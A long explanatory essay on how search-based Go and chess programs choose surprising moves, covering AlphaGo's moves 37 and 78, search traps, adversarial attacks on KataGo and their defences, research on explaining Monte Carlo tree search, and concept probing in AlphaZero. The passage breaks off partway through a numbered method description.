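KataGo, an open-source Go program, is much stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have made another exchange first and then played the same shoulder hit. A recent KataGo network gives that move a probability of about 25% before any search. This is 2,500 times AlphaGo's figure, but the two don't conflict, because KataGo's network learned from its own searches in games against itself, not from human games.

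KataGo's higher prior makes the move a serious candidate after a single network evaluation, which counts against one popular explanation. *Some questions after move 37* (2016), an essay written two days after the game, claims that no human observer could calculate far enough ahead to understand the move's later significance. But the plausible continuations are fairly simple, with no long tactical fight to resolve. The hard part is judging whether the resulting arrangement of stones will be an advantage over the next 50 to 100 moves. Professionals in 2016 could have followed the continuations, but they had learned from experience to see the exchange as bad. The surprise therefore came mainly from a convention that failed in this position and from benefits spread over the whole board.

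KataGo's prior does not show that AlphaGo also recognised the move at once. AlphaGo's value network may have rated the move highly as soon as the search tried it, or the search may have favoured it because of positions deeper in the tree. The published facts are not enough to tell which happened.

Move 37 looks less important in KataGo's analysis than in the accounts of Hassabis, who calls it decisive, and Google DeepMind, whose page calls it pivotal. KataGo's evaluation hardly changes over that move and the next few, Lee's reply was sound, and both players had other moves that were about as good.

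The steady evaluation is weak evidence by itself. A program's estimate before a move is already based on the player finding a good one, so even the only winning move may leave the estimate unchanged. Equally good alternatives are stronger evidence, because they mean AlphaGo could have played something more ordinary without harming its chances.

The players' accounts don't identify move 37 as a turning point either. Lee told the press that he had never felt ahead, according to American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016). The Korean professional Yoo Changhyuk blamed the defeat on mistakes Lee made late in the game, when he had used up his two hours and was playing against a countdown. Move 37 was a good and surprising move, but it probably didn't win the game by itself.

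### Whether "the search found it best" is an explanation

AlphaGo's search found move 37 best. Knowing this rules out the possibility that Huang put the stone in the wrong place or that a person chose the move. *Some questions after move 37* compares it with an earlier move by IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, the 36th in a game against Garry Kasparov, which led to an accusation that people had helped the machine. Knowing that the search found the move best also rules out simple imitation of human players, since the policy network alone would have played something else.

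The objection is that these words only restate the choice. AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, so "best" means little more than "chosen". The same explanation fits every move AlphaGo selected by search, including the mistakes in the game it lost. The explanation doesn't show why the stone belonged on the fifth line, or why a more conventional move was worse.

The objection is right about that comparison. A better answer would name the rival move, give the two values, and show the replies that account for the difference. But it would still rest on the networks' estimates of later positions, and a player could ask why those positions are good. Dean basically agrees with a remark in the film that AlphaGo is "really a very, very simple program". The search procedure is simple enough to describe in a few pages, but the knowledge that decides between two moves is in the networks' weights,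 and no comparable description of it exists.

Human experts have a similar difficulty. According to the film, great Go players sometimes explain a move only by saying that it felt right. "The search found it best" can satisfy a spectator who wonders whether move 37 was an accident, but a player learning when to use a fifth-line shoulder hit needs to know which features of the position made it work, and the search result alone does not identify them.

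## When the surprising choice is a mistake

By the fourth game in Seoul, AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol three times and had played several moves that looked wrong and turned out well. Its strength was a good reason to trust its next move, even a strange one, but the strangeness itself was not a reason. Suppose a strong program makes 1,000 moves, 20 of them mistakes, and experts find 5% of the good moves and 30% of the mistakes strange. That gives 49 strange good moves and 6 strange mistakes, so 11% of the strange moves are mistakes, compared with 1.5% of the others. Strangeness would be evidence that a move is good only if mistakes looked strange less often than good moves do.

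These invented figures also depend on the positions being typical. An opponent who knows which positions a program misplays can steer the game into them, and the program's usual error rate is then a poor predictor of whether its next move is a mistake.

### Trap positions in chess

Some moves lose within a few turns even though a search that averages outcomes gives them acceptable scores. In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) define a player as at risk in a position if one of the available moves gives the opponent a k-move winning strategy, meaning the opponent can win in k moves whatever the player replies. They call the position after that move a level-k search trap. The level counts both sides' turns, so in a level-3 trap the opponent moves, the player replies and the opponent wins.

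Ramanujan and colleagues looked only at shallow traps, because a loss that the opponent can't find does no harm.

Researchers took positions from 200 grandmaster games and from 200 games in which a program played a random move a third of the time. After 47 turns, counting both sides, about 12% of the grandmaster positions and up to 15% of the others contained a shallow trap. The researchers found traps at every stage of the game they examined.

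They then ran UCT on positions with traps, letting it process as many positions as a minimax search would need to find the trap. The table gives UCT's estimates for one position at each level, on a scale from −1 to +1. The correct value of the trap move is −1 in every row.

| Level of the trap | UCT's best move | Minimax search's best move | Trap move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.092 | −0.250 |
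| 3 | +0.020 | +0.013 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.063 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.009 | +0.004 |

UCT ranked the trap move last of the three each time, but at levels 5 and 7 it scored this immediately disastrous move within 0.01 of its top-ranked move. With margins that small, the search is likely to choose a bad move sooner or later. Ramanujan and colleagues expect the same problem with "soft traps", which lose material instead of the game.

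More search helped little, even when UCT started from the trap position itself, so that every simulation passed through it, and was allowed ten times as many simulations as the number of positions minimax had to examine. UCT soon identified the level-3 trap. For the deeper traps, its estimate usually stayed above −0.15, although some runs found the level-7 trap. UCT had plenty of time but searched in the wrong places. In the level-7 trap, nearly 95% of the simulations went deeper than the seven steps that decide the game, some of them to step 20.

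Averaging hides such a trap because the search must find the opponent's winning answer to every reply. Suppose each side always has 30 legal moves, and only one of the opponent's moves wins at each turn. The search then has to find winning answers to 30 replies in a level-3 trap and to 900 sequences of replies in a level-5 trap. Until it has found them all, it keeps choosing the replies it has not yet refuted, which still have good averages. Random rollouts rarely reveal the level-5 trap, since a random opponent finds three winning moves in a row once in 27,000 games. A minimax search that reaches the right depth avoids this delay because it replaces the earlier estimate with the proven loss instead of averaging the two.

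Search can make mistakes even without weak rollouts. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) reports that UCT played chess worse than a shallow minimax search even when it had a good evaluation function. AlphaZero's later results against Stockfish show how much a strong network can compensate, but the search can still miss a refutation if the move's prior is very low or the value network misjudges the positions that follow.

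A Go player can lose a large group of stones, and with it the game, to a narrow sequence of moves, although Ramanujan and colleagues thought shallow traps highly unlikely in Go, where games rarely end abruptly.

### Move 78

Lee Sedol played White in the fourth game, on 13 March 2016. AlphaGo had a strong position until Lee played move 78, a wedge (a stone placed between two enemy stones). Google put the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000, the same figure as for move 37. AlphaGo replied badly, never recovered, and resigned after 180 moves.

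Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo made its mistake at move 79 but "thought" it was doing well until move 87, according to WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016). He explained that by "thought" he meant only the output of the value network, which was around 70% at move 79 and "then dived on move 87". AlphaGo made three moves between those two.

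If the mistake was at move 79, a better reply would have kept AlphaGo in the game, so Lee's wedge did not win by force. Go players argued about this at the time. In the Go forum discussion *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, Solomon withdrew an earlier suggestion that the wedge was a kind of bluff, calling it the best move available and the one most likely to cause AlphaGo to make a mistake.

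DeepMind explained the cause only in general terms. eTeknix's *Go Grandmaster Applauded After Consolation Win Against Google AI* quotes Hassabis as saying after the game, "We're not sure what happened yet." David Silver, the lead researcher, said that because AlphaGo learned from self-play, it was hard to predict where there would be "holes in its knowledge". He added that a strong player might be able to push the program into one, according to the news site beSUCCESS. In June 2016, Aja Huang said the team had fixed the weakness.

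David Ormerod, a commentator at the website Go Game Guru, offered a more specific explanation before any analysis of the moves was available. He blamed a known weakness of Monte Carlo tree search, which can neglect a branch that looks unimportant and so miss the one sequence that matters.

The low prior for move 78 may explain why AlphaGo allowed the wedge, since its search at move 77 could have given that reply few visits or none. But the prior can't explain the mistake at move 79, because the stone was already on the board when that search began. That mistake must have come from later moves that the search explored too little, from wrong evaluations of the resulting positions, or from both. Hassabis's figures show that the value estimate was wrong, or at least far too slow to fall, but they don't show how much the search contributed.

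AlphaGo also played some baffling moves in this game. The Verge Today's *Alphago deepmind go match 4 result* reports that commentators wondered whether they were mistakes or unusual strategies that would work later, as others had that week. An averaging search can produce pointless moves in a lost position. Suppose every solid move loses, but the program can also make a threat that has one obvious answer. A few simulations include wrong answers, so the threat gets a slightly higher average than the solid moves. The program makes the threat, the opponent answers it correctly, and the program may be worse off than before. Nobody outside DeepMind can say whether this happened in game four.

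A win doesn't prove that a strange move was good, because a strong enough program can win in spite of a mistake. AlphaGo won the fifth game after an early move that looked like a mistake. Hassabis wrote that the move could also have been creative and effective. Michael Redmond said that move 48 of that game looked like a mistake similar to the one in game four.

### Beating superhuman Go programs with a weak strategy

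Lee found a weakness in AlphaGo's play during a game. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for one systematically in KataGo. They trained an adversary program on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it learned to beat this opponent rather than to play well.

The first adversary tricked KataGo, which was playing without search, into passing too early and ending the game while behind on points. After a simple rule against early passing was added, KataGo won all 1,000 games against this adversary. Wang and colleagues then repeated the training and got an adversary that lets KataGo build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo makes errors in these positions that a human player would avoid.

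| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 simulations. With ten million, over 2,000 times as many, it still lost most of its games. The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance, but the overall decline is clear. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on good home hardware, so searching further is hardly a practical fix.

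The adversary itself loses to amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned its strategy from its games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving the program nine handicap stones. Other people have since used similar attacks against several leading Go programs.

During these games KataGo typically estimated its winning chance at over 99% until shortly before it lost the ring, often until one move before. Search probably helps so little because most positions in the tree contain the same ring. The network overrates these positions, so the estimate falls only when enough simulations reach the capture. A planner with a learned model can fail similarly when it exploits an error in the model, but KataGo had the exact rules and the error was in its evaluation.

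### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's training games, 0.08% at first, from positions in which the attack was already in progress. The retrained networks soon defended well against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against one of these networks. The adversary won 47% of games with a slightly different version of the same attack when the network ran 4,096 simulations per move.

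In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, which can connect distant points on the board directly. A convolutional network builds its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network learns a local test of whether a group is safe that fails for large rings.

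Each defence made attacks harder, but new adversaries still beat every defended program. The table gives results for attacks on rings, with two figures where the amount of search varied. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI.

| Defended program | KataGo-style simulations per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
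| Same program | 65,536 | 27% |
| Trained on attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

More search did weaken some attacks. One adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used for the nine-round program, beat it in 81% of games when the program ran 512 simulations per move, but in only 4% when it ran 4,096. Another attack, which did not involve rings, got the December 2023 program to give away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games at 512 simulations but was also less effective against longer searches.

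Tseng and colleagues conclude that a program is fairly easy to protect against a known attack but not against the next one. People see only subtle differences between the attacks and defend against all of them about equally well, but what the program learned from one version carried over poorly to others. Since the transformer had the same weakness, the researchers suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only opponents with its own habits may never need to learn how to judge a large ring. They suggest training against a much wider range of attacks, or using methods that look for weaknesses across many different opponents.

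A network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers has given more encouraging results. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that, on 24 games from the original adversary, this design lowered the probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. But that adversary had learned to beat KataGo, not the new network. Earlier defences also did well against old attacks, so an adversary trained against the new network would be a harder test.

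KataGo has kept getting stronger, and its training site released strong new networks in March and April 2026. Their ratings are based on games against other KataGo networks. These ratings would not reveal a weakness that all the networks share, because none of them plays to exploit it. In an undated Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator still lists circular groups among the difficulties of Go programs.

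In ordinary play, programs remain much stronger than people. Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, beat KataGo 2–1 in 2026 with a two-stone head start and extra time, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026). Pelrine, however, could give a KataGo program a nine-stone head start and still win by using its blind spot.

### How an observer can test a strange move

The simplest test is to let the program search for longer. If it then makes a different choice, the original was probably a product of too little search. A repeated choice is less informative, because even with twice the search time, the program may not have tried an important reply with a very low prior. The search also cannot average out an error that the network makes throughout the tree, as KataGo's losses at ten million simulations show.

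A second program can be a useful check if it makes different mistakes. If two programs each misjudge 4% of positions and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.16% of positions. If the second is wrong in half the positions that the first misjudges, both are wrong in 2%. Go programs trained by self-play are closer to the second case, since the attack on rings worked against several of them. A program with different training is a better check. The adversary's own value network was less confident than KataGo's in their games, and its estimates changed more slowly. But the adversary loses to amateurs, so its estimates are less reliable in normal positions.

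When two programs disagree, an observer still has to decide which is right. In the chess fortress described earlier, one who trusted Stockfish's deeper search over the network without search would have chosen the wrong program.

On its own, a stable evaluation is weak evidence that a move is good, because the program may keep making the same error. AlphaGo's estimate was still around 70% when it made its mistake, and KataGo's often stayed above 99% until the ring was almost lost. An unstable evaluation is a good reason to look more closely, but it isn't proof of a mistake. In a complicated fight, a sound search may raise and lower its estimate repeatedly as it finds new replies.

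The strongest test is to check the critical line, in which the opponent makes the most dangerous replies. If the opponent can force a win, the move was a mistake, whatever the program's estimate. The line can be hard to find because the search tree may not contain it. If the program had examined the refutation properly, it would usually have avoided the move. Someone who suspects a particular reply can play it on the board and start a new search from there, which removes the effect of that reply's low prior.

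A search that starts after the surprising move can also fail, because a later move in the line may have an equally low prior. AlphaGo's search at move 79 started with Lee's wedge already on the board, and AlphaGo still chose the wrong answer. Showing that a move is sound takes more work than refuting it, since the observer has to find an adequate answer to every serious reply. For a quiet move early in a game of Go, nobody can follow all the replies to a clear result, so the check ends in positions that a player or a network has to estimate.

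## Explanations read from the search tree

To check a strange move, a person needs to know which moves the program compared it with and what the program predicted would follow. A tree search records both in its visit counts and average outcomes. But a tree can hold thousands or millions of positions, too many for anyone to read, so researchers have written programs that select the relevant parts and describe them in words.

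### What a finished tree contains

| Part of the tree | Question it helps to answer | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visit counts at the root | Which move did the program prefer, and how clearly? | They give no reason for the preference |
| Average outcomes | How good is each move, by the program's estimate? | They are unreliable for moves with few visits |
| Principal variation | What did the program expect to happen next? | It is one line out of many |
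| Rejected branches | Why not another move? What if the opponent replies differently? | The search may have explored them very little |
| Priors and network values, if the program uses a network | Did the move look promising from the start? | The tree doesn't record how the network arrived at them |

The principal variation is the sequence of moves and replies that the search ranks best for both sides. A program can find it by starting at the root and following the most visited move at each node. If that move always receives 60% of the visits, a line of eight moves accounts for only 0.6⁸, or about 1.7%, of the simulations, though it may still be the most likely single line.

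In the earlier choice between moves A and B, B has 978 visits and an average of 0.60 after 1,000 simulations, which answers "why B?" in the program's own terms. "Why not A?" asks for a contrastive explanation, which compares the chosen action with a particular alternative. The tree supplies a good one, because A lost all 13 simulations in which the opponent played the refutation and won the other nine. "What if the opponent replies at random?" is harder to answer from the tree. The search tried each of the opponent's nine losing replies only once, so in a real game any estimate of A's chances would be little more than a guess.

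### The programme for explainable search

Baier and Kaisers proposed explaining search as a research field of its own in *Explainable Search* (2020). Most work on explaining AI dealt with a single output of a neural network or with a whole policy. A chess student who wants to know which lines of play the program compared gets little from either. A picture showing that the upper left corner of the board mattered most leaves out what could happen there, and a general account of how the program plays is too vague.

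Baier and Kaisers expect explanation to be a conversation, since one answer will rarely be enough. They also want the program and the user to inform each other, because neither can be sure of the best action. Over a longer collaboration, the program should keep track of what the user already understands. It could also take explanation into account while it searches, for example by preferring actions that a busy supervisor will find easy to follow. The last two problems on their list concern things missing from the tree, namely reasons in branches the search never explored and evaluations from a neural network.

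In *Towards Explainable MCTS*, Baier and Kaisers (2020) built a first set of tools for the board games Connect Four and Breakthrough. The user types a command after the search finishes.

| Command | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Explain decision | Shows the principal variation and its main alternatives, then compares the chosen move with all the others together |
| Why not | Compares the chosen move with one that the user names |
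| Explore | Lets the user walk through the tree and ask the same questions at any position |
| Think about | Searches the user's move further and reports whether the recommendation changes |
| Expect response | Repeats the search on the assumption that the opponent always gives a certain reply to a certain move |
| Search together | Repeats the search and asks the user for advice at important positions |

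For each answer, the program first cuts the tree down to a few moves and positions, then summarises the simulations below them by counting how often certain events occurred. For example, a piece might be lost in 70% of the simulated games after the user's move and in 20% after the program's. A player can understand that more easily than a difference of 0.15 between two averages.

Such counts can still mislead about causes. One of the tools colours each square of the board by how strongly owning it correlates with winning. A square can have a strong colour because owning it helps a side win, or because the side that is already winning tends to occupy it late in the game.

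### What users found helpful

In *Explainable Search*, Sironi, Wilbik and Winands (2023) asked people to rate different kinds of explanation for SameGame, a single-player puzzle. The player clears a board of coloured blocks by removing groups of the same colour. Removing a group of n blocks earns (n − 2)² points, so one large group scores far more than several small ones.

In one position, the search recommends a move at F11. One explanation, taken from the search statistics, is the move's best score of 1,481 points and its 3,307,849 visits. Another, taken from the board, is that the move helps to join blocks of one colour, and that two moves later the player can remove a group of 40 for 38², or 1,444 points, nearly the whole score. Both are correct, but only the second gives a player an idea to use in another game.

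Sironi and colleagues prepared nine kinds of explanation, which differed in how much of the search tree they covered and whether they used search statistics, features of the board or both. Twenty-two people rated their usefulness from 1 to 5.

| Part of the tree covered | Statistics | Board features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The move alone | 2.05 | 3.59 | 2.95 |
| The move and its alternatives | 2.77 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
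| The moves that follow | 2.59 | 3.91 | 3.55 |
| Average | 2.47 | 3.79 | 3.50 |

Participants found statistics alone the least useful, even though 18 of the 22 described themselves as experienced in AI. Adding statistics to board features helped only when the explanation compared alternatives. Each kind of explanation came with a different board position, so the positions may have caused some of the differences.

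Sironi and colleagues also included a deliberately deceptive explanation in the survey. It gave bad features as reasons for the recommended move and good features as reasons against another. Participants still rated it 3.45 for usefulness, well above the average for true search statistics. Sironi and colleagues suspect that its length made it look complete and distracted people from checking it.

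An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the choice. The deceptive text was not faithful and didn't make sense as an argument, yet people rated it fairly useful, so user ratings are a poor test of faithfulness.

### A move that is usually poor

Board features work well in SameGame because a programmer knows which ones matter. Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, wanted explanations for Ludii, a system with more than 1,400 games, many of them little known. Their program draws on extra statistics that improved versions of MCTS already collect to guide simulations, and it uses no knowledge of any particular game.

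Their most instructive example comes from Breakthrough, a game in which pieces move forward one step at a time and the first player to reach the far side wins. The program moved a piece from E4 to D5. The table compares this move with the next best, C6 to B7, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win).

| | E4 to D5 (played) | C6 to B7 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all simulated games with this move, at any stage | 0.275 | 0.499 |
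| Average when the move answers the opponent's previous move | 0.720 | 0.476 |
| Average in this position | 0.748 | 0.482 |
| Visits in this position | 5,146 | 197 |

The first and third rows show a rule of thumb and its exception. The chosen move is clearly worse than the alternative over all simulated games, but clearly better in this position, with an estimated winning probability of 87% against 74%. An observer who thinks the move is usually poor is right about the simulated games, and the program is right to play it here if its estimate for this position is accurate.

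The second row shows that the move does well as an answer to what the opponent has just played, but this adds little independent evidence to explain the exception. The average covers 5,411 cases, only slightly more than the 5,146 visits in this position, so most of those cases are probably the same simulations counted again. None of the figures identifies the feature of the position that makes the move good.

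The program also uses fixed templates to turn the statistics into sentences, and these can mislead even when the numbers are correct. In the Breakthrough example, the text calls the chosen move "significantly better (at least 85.99%)" than the other replies. The 85.99% is the move's estimated winning probability, (1 + 0.720)/2, and its lead over the alternative is only about 12 percentage points.

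A position from Gomoku shows a more serious problem. The program chose a move with an estimated winning probability of 55%, but the text lists 89 of the 221 available moves as highly likely wins, the best of them at 100%. The search had run an average of about 16 simulations on each move other than the chosen one, and only a handful on some. The position was even, so a perfect record almost certainly comes from very few simulations. The text faithfully attributes the choice to another statistic that the search used, but a user who reads about 89 likely wins will wonder why the program didn't play one of them.

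Explanations can be much firmer near the end of a game. In another Breakthrough position, the chosen move had an average of only 0.46, but the search had proved that it wins in two turns. That proof fully explains the move, so the average is irrelevant. Kowalski and colleagues present their program as a proof of concept and haven't tested it with users.

### Translating questions into logic

Outside games, users of a planner often ask about a particular outcome. *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024) describes a transport service that uses MCTS to assign each passenger to a vehicle. A dispatcher might ask whether a passenger will arrive late, or why the planner didn't send the nearest vehicle.

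Their program puts such questions into computation tree logic, a formal language for statements about branching futures. It has symbols for "in every branch" (A) and "in at least one branch" (E), and for "at every step" (G) and "at some step" (F). "Will the passenger arrive on time?" becomes

AG(estimated arrival ≤ requested arrival + allowed delay).

The formula is true if the condition holds at every step of every branch. The program checks each position in the tree, records each violation, and fills in a text template with the results.

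A single late arrival makes the formula false, so the program also reports how often and how badly the plan fails. In one sample answer, based on about 150 simulated futures, it reports that about 10% of arrivals are late and that the average delay is 23 minutes, with a range from 19 to 27. The 10% is a share of the positions in the tree, and the search adds more positions where results look good, so the figure may differ from the passenger's real chance of being late.

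The translation from question to formula has to be exact, because a program that checks the wrong formula gives a correct answer to a different question. AG(late) means that the passenger is late in every future, while EF(late) means that the passenger is late in at least one. The paper gives two versions of the question about late arrival, one with "late" after AG and the other with "on time" after AG.

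To answer "why not this vehicle?", the program first checks fixed limits such as the number of seats. If the vehicle would be overfull, that is a complete explanation, because the planner is not allowed to choose it. Otherwise, the program compares pick-up and drop-off times. This comparison is less certain to reflect why the search rejected the vehicle, because the search maximises a weighted sum that also includes the share of requests the service can meet. The vehicle might arrive late, but the search might have rejected it mainly because choosing it would leave other passengers without transport.

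In a survey of 82 people, these explanations scored higher than both a map and a picture of the search tree on understanding, satisfaction, completeness and help in judging the planner's reliability. The advantage was larger among the roughly 40% of participants who knew nothing about MCTS. The survey collected only opinions, so it doesn't show whether the explanations helped anyone spot a bad assignment.

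*Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets users ask questions in their own words. A language model sorts each question into one of 26 types and writes it as a logical formula. Ordinary software then evaluates the formula on the search tree, and the language model puts the result into words.

The researchers tested this on 620 questions, using an automatic measure of factual consistency. With one attempt per question, Llama 3.1 scored 26% by itself and 68% within the system. For OpenAI's models, the figures were 42% and 72%. More than a quarter of the answers therefore failed the check even with the logic. The paper doesn't report how much of the search tree the unaided models were given, so part of the gain may come from access to the evidence.

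### Letting a language model read the tree

An expert has to define the formulas' variables and the permitted types of question for each application. Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, make this criticism of LogiEx, which combines a language model with hand-written logic in the same way. A small change to the planning problem can require the expert to revise the definitions.

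Their alternative, published in May 2026, does not use the logic. A language model works out which state, action or sequence the user is asking about. A hand-written rule then checks whether the search tree holds enough evidence, and if it doesn't, the planner searches further from that point. The language model then writes the answer using the relevant figures.

Lu and colleagues tested the system on FrozenLake, a small grid on which an agent has to reach a goal without sliding into a hole. Of the 21 questions they wrote, the model correctly identified the state in 20 and the type of question in 18, but the action in only 15, or 71.4%. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 50% and 86%. If the model identifies the wrong action, its answer may be useless to the user even if the rest is accurate.

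The researchers checked whether each answer mentioned the required evidence, such as the chosen action and its risk. Fifteen of the 21 answers passed every check. The checks did not establish that an answer was correct or clear, and the paper reports no user study.

The paper's sample answer shows why mentioning the evidence isn't enough. The user asks why the agent chose Left. The answer first gives Down's high risk, 34.1%, as the reason the agent rejected it. A few lines later, it lists the risk as 78.4% for Down and 58.4% for Left. If the first figure were right, Down would be the safer action and the stated reason would be wrong. Lu and colleagues criticise the answer for its length and for omitting one available action, but they don't mention the contradiction.

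Under the rules of the game, 78.4% is a plausible risk for Down and 34.1% is impossible. The ice sends the agent in the chosen direction or to either side of it, each with probability one third. In the standard four-by-four version, the agent's cell has a hole on its left and another on its right. Trying to go left therefore ends in a hole one time in three, while trying to go down does so two times in three, and later steps add to the risk. Going left is safer than going down, even though walking towards a hole looks absurd at first. The generated answer doesn't include this explanation.

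On the same map, an attempt to go right leads to a hole, the cell above or the cell below, each with probability one third, just like an attempt to go left. If both holes carry the same penalty, the two actions are equally good, and the small difference between their averages in the tree (−0.733 for Left and −0.761 for Right) must come from chance in the simulations. A faithful answer to "why Left rather than Right?" would then be that the agent had no good reason to prefer either. The language model's explanation is instead that Left has a relatively lower risk.

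Software could catch the first error by comparing every number in the text with the tree. The second error is treating a difference between two noisy estimates as a reason, and the same check would miss it because the figures for Left and Right may match the tree perfectly. Baier and Kaisers reduce this risk by using confidence intervals to choose the wording, so their program can describe one move as definitely worse and another as possibly equal.

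### When the answer is not in the tree

A search saves time by ignoring moves that look bad, and these are often the moves that people ask about. Baier and Kaisers give the example of a chess student who wonders why the program didn't capture the enemy queen. If the capture leads to an obviously bad exchange, a well-trained program may hardly search it, so the tree doesn't contain the exchange that the student needs to see.

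In the earlier example, a search of 100,000 simulations would never have visited the move with a prior of 0.0001. The only faithful answer to "why not?" would be that the network gave the move a very low prior, and the search never tried it because the best move never looked bad enough. This answer doesn't tell a player what is wrong with the move.

The usual solution is to search again. The "think about" command does this, and An and colleagues' 2024 program extends the tree from an action the original search neglected. Planners without a search tree can do something similar. In *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, Sarwar (2025) modifies the planning problem to force the plan the user has in mind, solves it, and compares the result with the original plan.

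A new search can find reasons that played no part in the original decision. For example, it might find that the opponent wins by force after the queen capture. That is an excellent reason not to capture the queen, but the program hadn't found it when it chose its move. The new search may also favour the user's move, in which case it has corrected the decision instead of explaining it. A faithful explanation would give the original visit count and prior first, then the later finding as new evidence.

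Some "what if?" questions change the problem itself. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (Gigante, Leofante and Micheli, 2025) describes a delivery task in which the driver is at a coffee shop, the truck is at a depot, and the driver cannot walk between them. No plan can succeed, so there is none to explain. The paper's method looks for the smallest change that would make the task possible, such as having the driver start at the depot. A Go player also changes the problem by asking whether a move would still be good if one enemy stone stood elsewhere. The existing tree contains only futures of the real position, so the program has to build a new tree.

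### Estimates at the end of each line

Most of these explainers count events that a user can recognise, such as the capture of a piece or a late arrival. This is harder with programs like AlphaZero because most of their lines end in a network's estimate. A user who keeps asking why the program chose a move eventually reaches one of these estimates, such as a position rated 0.30, which nothing in the tree explains.

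Baier and Kaisers suggest highlighting positions where the search overturned the network's first estimate. Suppose the network gives a position 0.40, and after 500 visits the average has fallen to −0.20. An explainer can show the player the reply that caused most of the fall, so the player can see that the position was worse than it looked. But the new average rests on the network's estimates of later positions, which could also be wrong.

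Explaining the estimates themselves would require terms that people understand and that the network uses. In Baier and Kaisers' tools, a programmer chooses the terms, such as the safety of a piece, and these terms may not match anything in the network. Baier and Kaisers left extracting such concepts from neural networks to future work.

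## Whether people can learn and use the ideas behind the choices

Some researchers studying the ideas behind AlphaZero's estimates look inside the network for concepts that chess players already have. Others extract ideas that players may lack and try to teach those ideas to them.

### Familiar concepts in AlphaZero's network

AlphaZero never saw a human game, so its network could have learned human chess concepts only by rediscovering them. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested whether it had. They wrote each concept as a formula that a computer can evaluate in any position. One simple formula gives 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Other concepts, such as king safety and piece mobility, came from Stockfish 8's evaluation.

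They then trained probes, like those used on Leela's network, to calculate each concept from AlphaZero's activations. The probes recovered many concepts with high accuracy from the trained network but did much worse on a network with random weights.

McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's value for a position from the difference in the number of each kind of piece. The best-fitting weights settled close to the piece values that beginners learn. Material became important early in training, while king safety and mobility gained most of their weight after about 32,000 steps. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, saw a similar order in games between different versions of the program before he knew the other results. The version after 16,000 steps often misjudged material, while later versions differed more in how well they judged attacks on the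 king.

A probe shows that information is present in a network, but the network may not use it to choose a move. For example, probes could recover a Stockfish term called "imbalance" from AlphaZero's early layers, yet this term had almost no weight in predicting the network's value. McGrath and colleagues also studied the network without its search. Most of the other patterns they found in the later layers with an automatic method remained unexplained.

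In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues also found concepts harder to detect in later layers. They looked for six concepts, such as control of the centre, in the network of Ruoss and colleagues, which learned from Stockfish and plays without search. In the early layers, their best probes recognised a concept with up to 85% accuracy. By the 15th of 18 layers, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65%, where random guessing would score 50%.

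The same researchers collected 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings are useless. Probes trained on standard chess were less accurate on these positions. The drop is given as 10–20% in the paper's abstract, but as 1.5 to 12 percentage points in the detailed results, with an average of about 8.

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies more on memorised patterns than on abstract concepts. The evidence for this is weak, because the probes had also seen only standard positions. A probe may fail on Chess960 even if the network still represents the concept there, but slightly differently. Training probes on Chess960 alone didn't restore the accuracy, but 40 positions per concept may have been too little data.

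### Extracting new concepts from the search

A list of human concepts can't reveal an idea that people don't have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, therefore started from the choices AlphaZero makes. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps to solve a task, and they look for it as follows:

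1. Collect positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, prefer different moves. The ideas that separate these versions are ones the program learned late.
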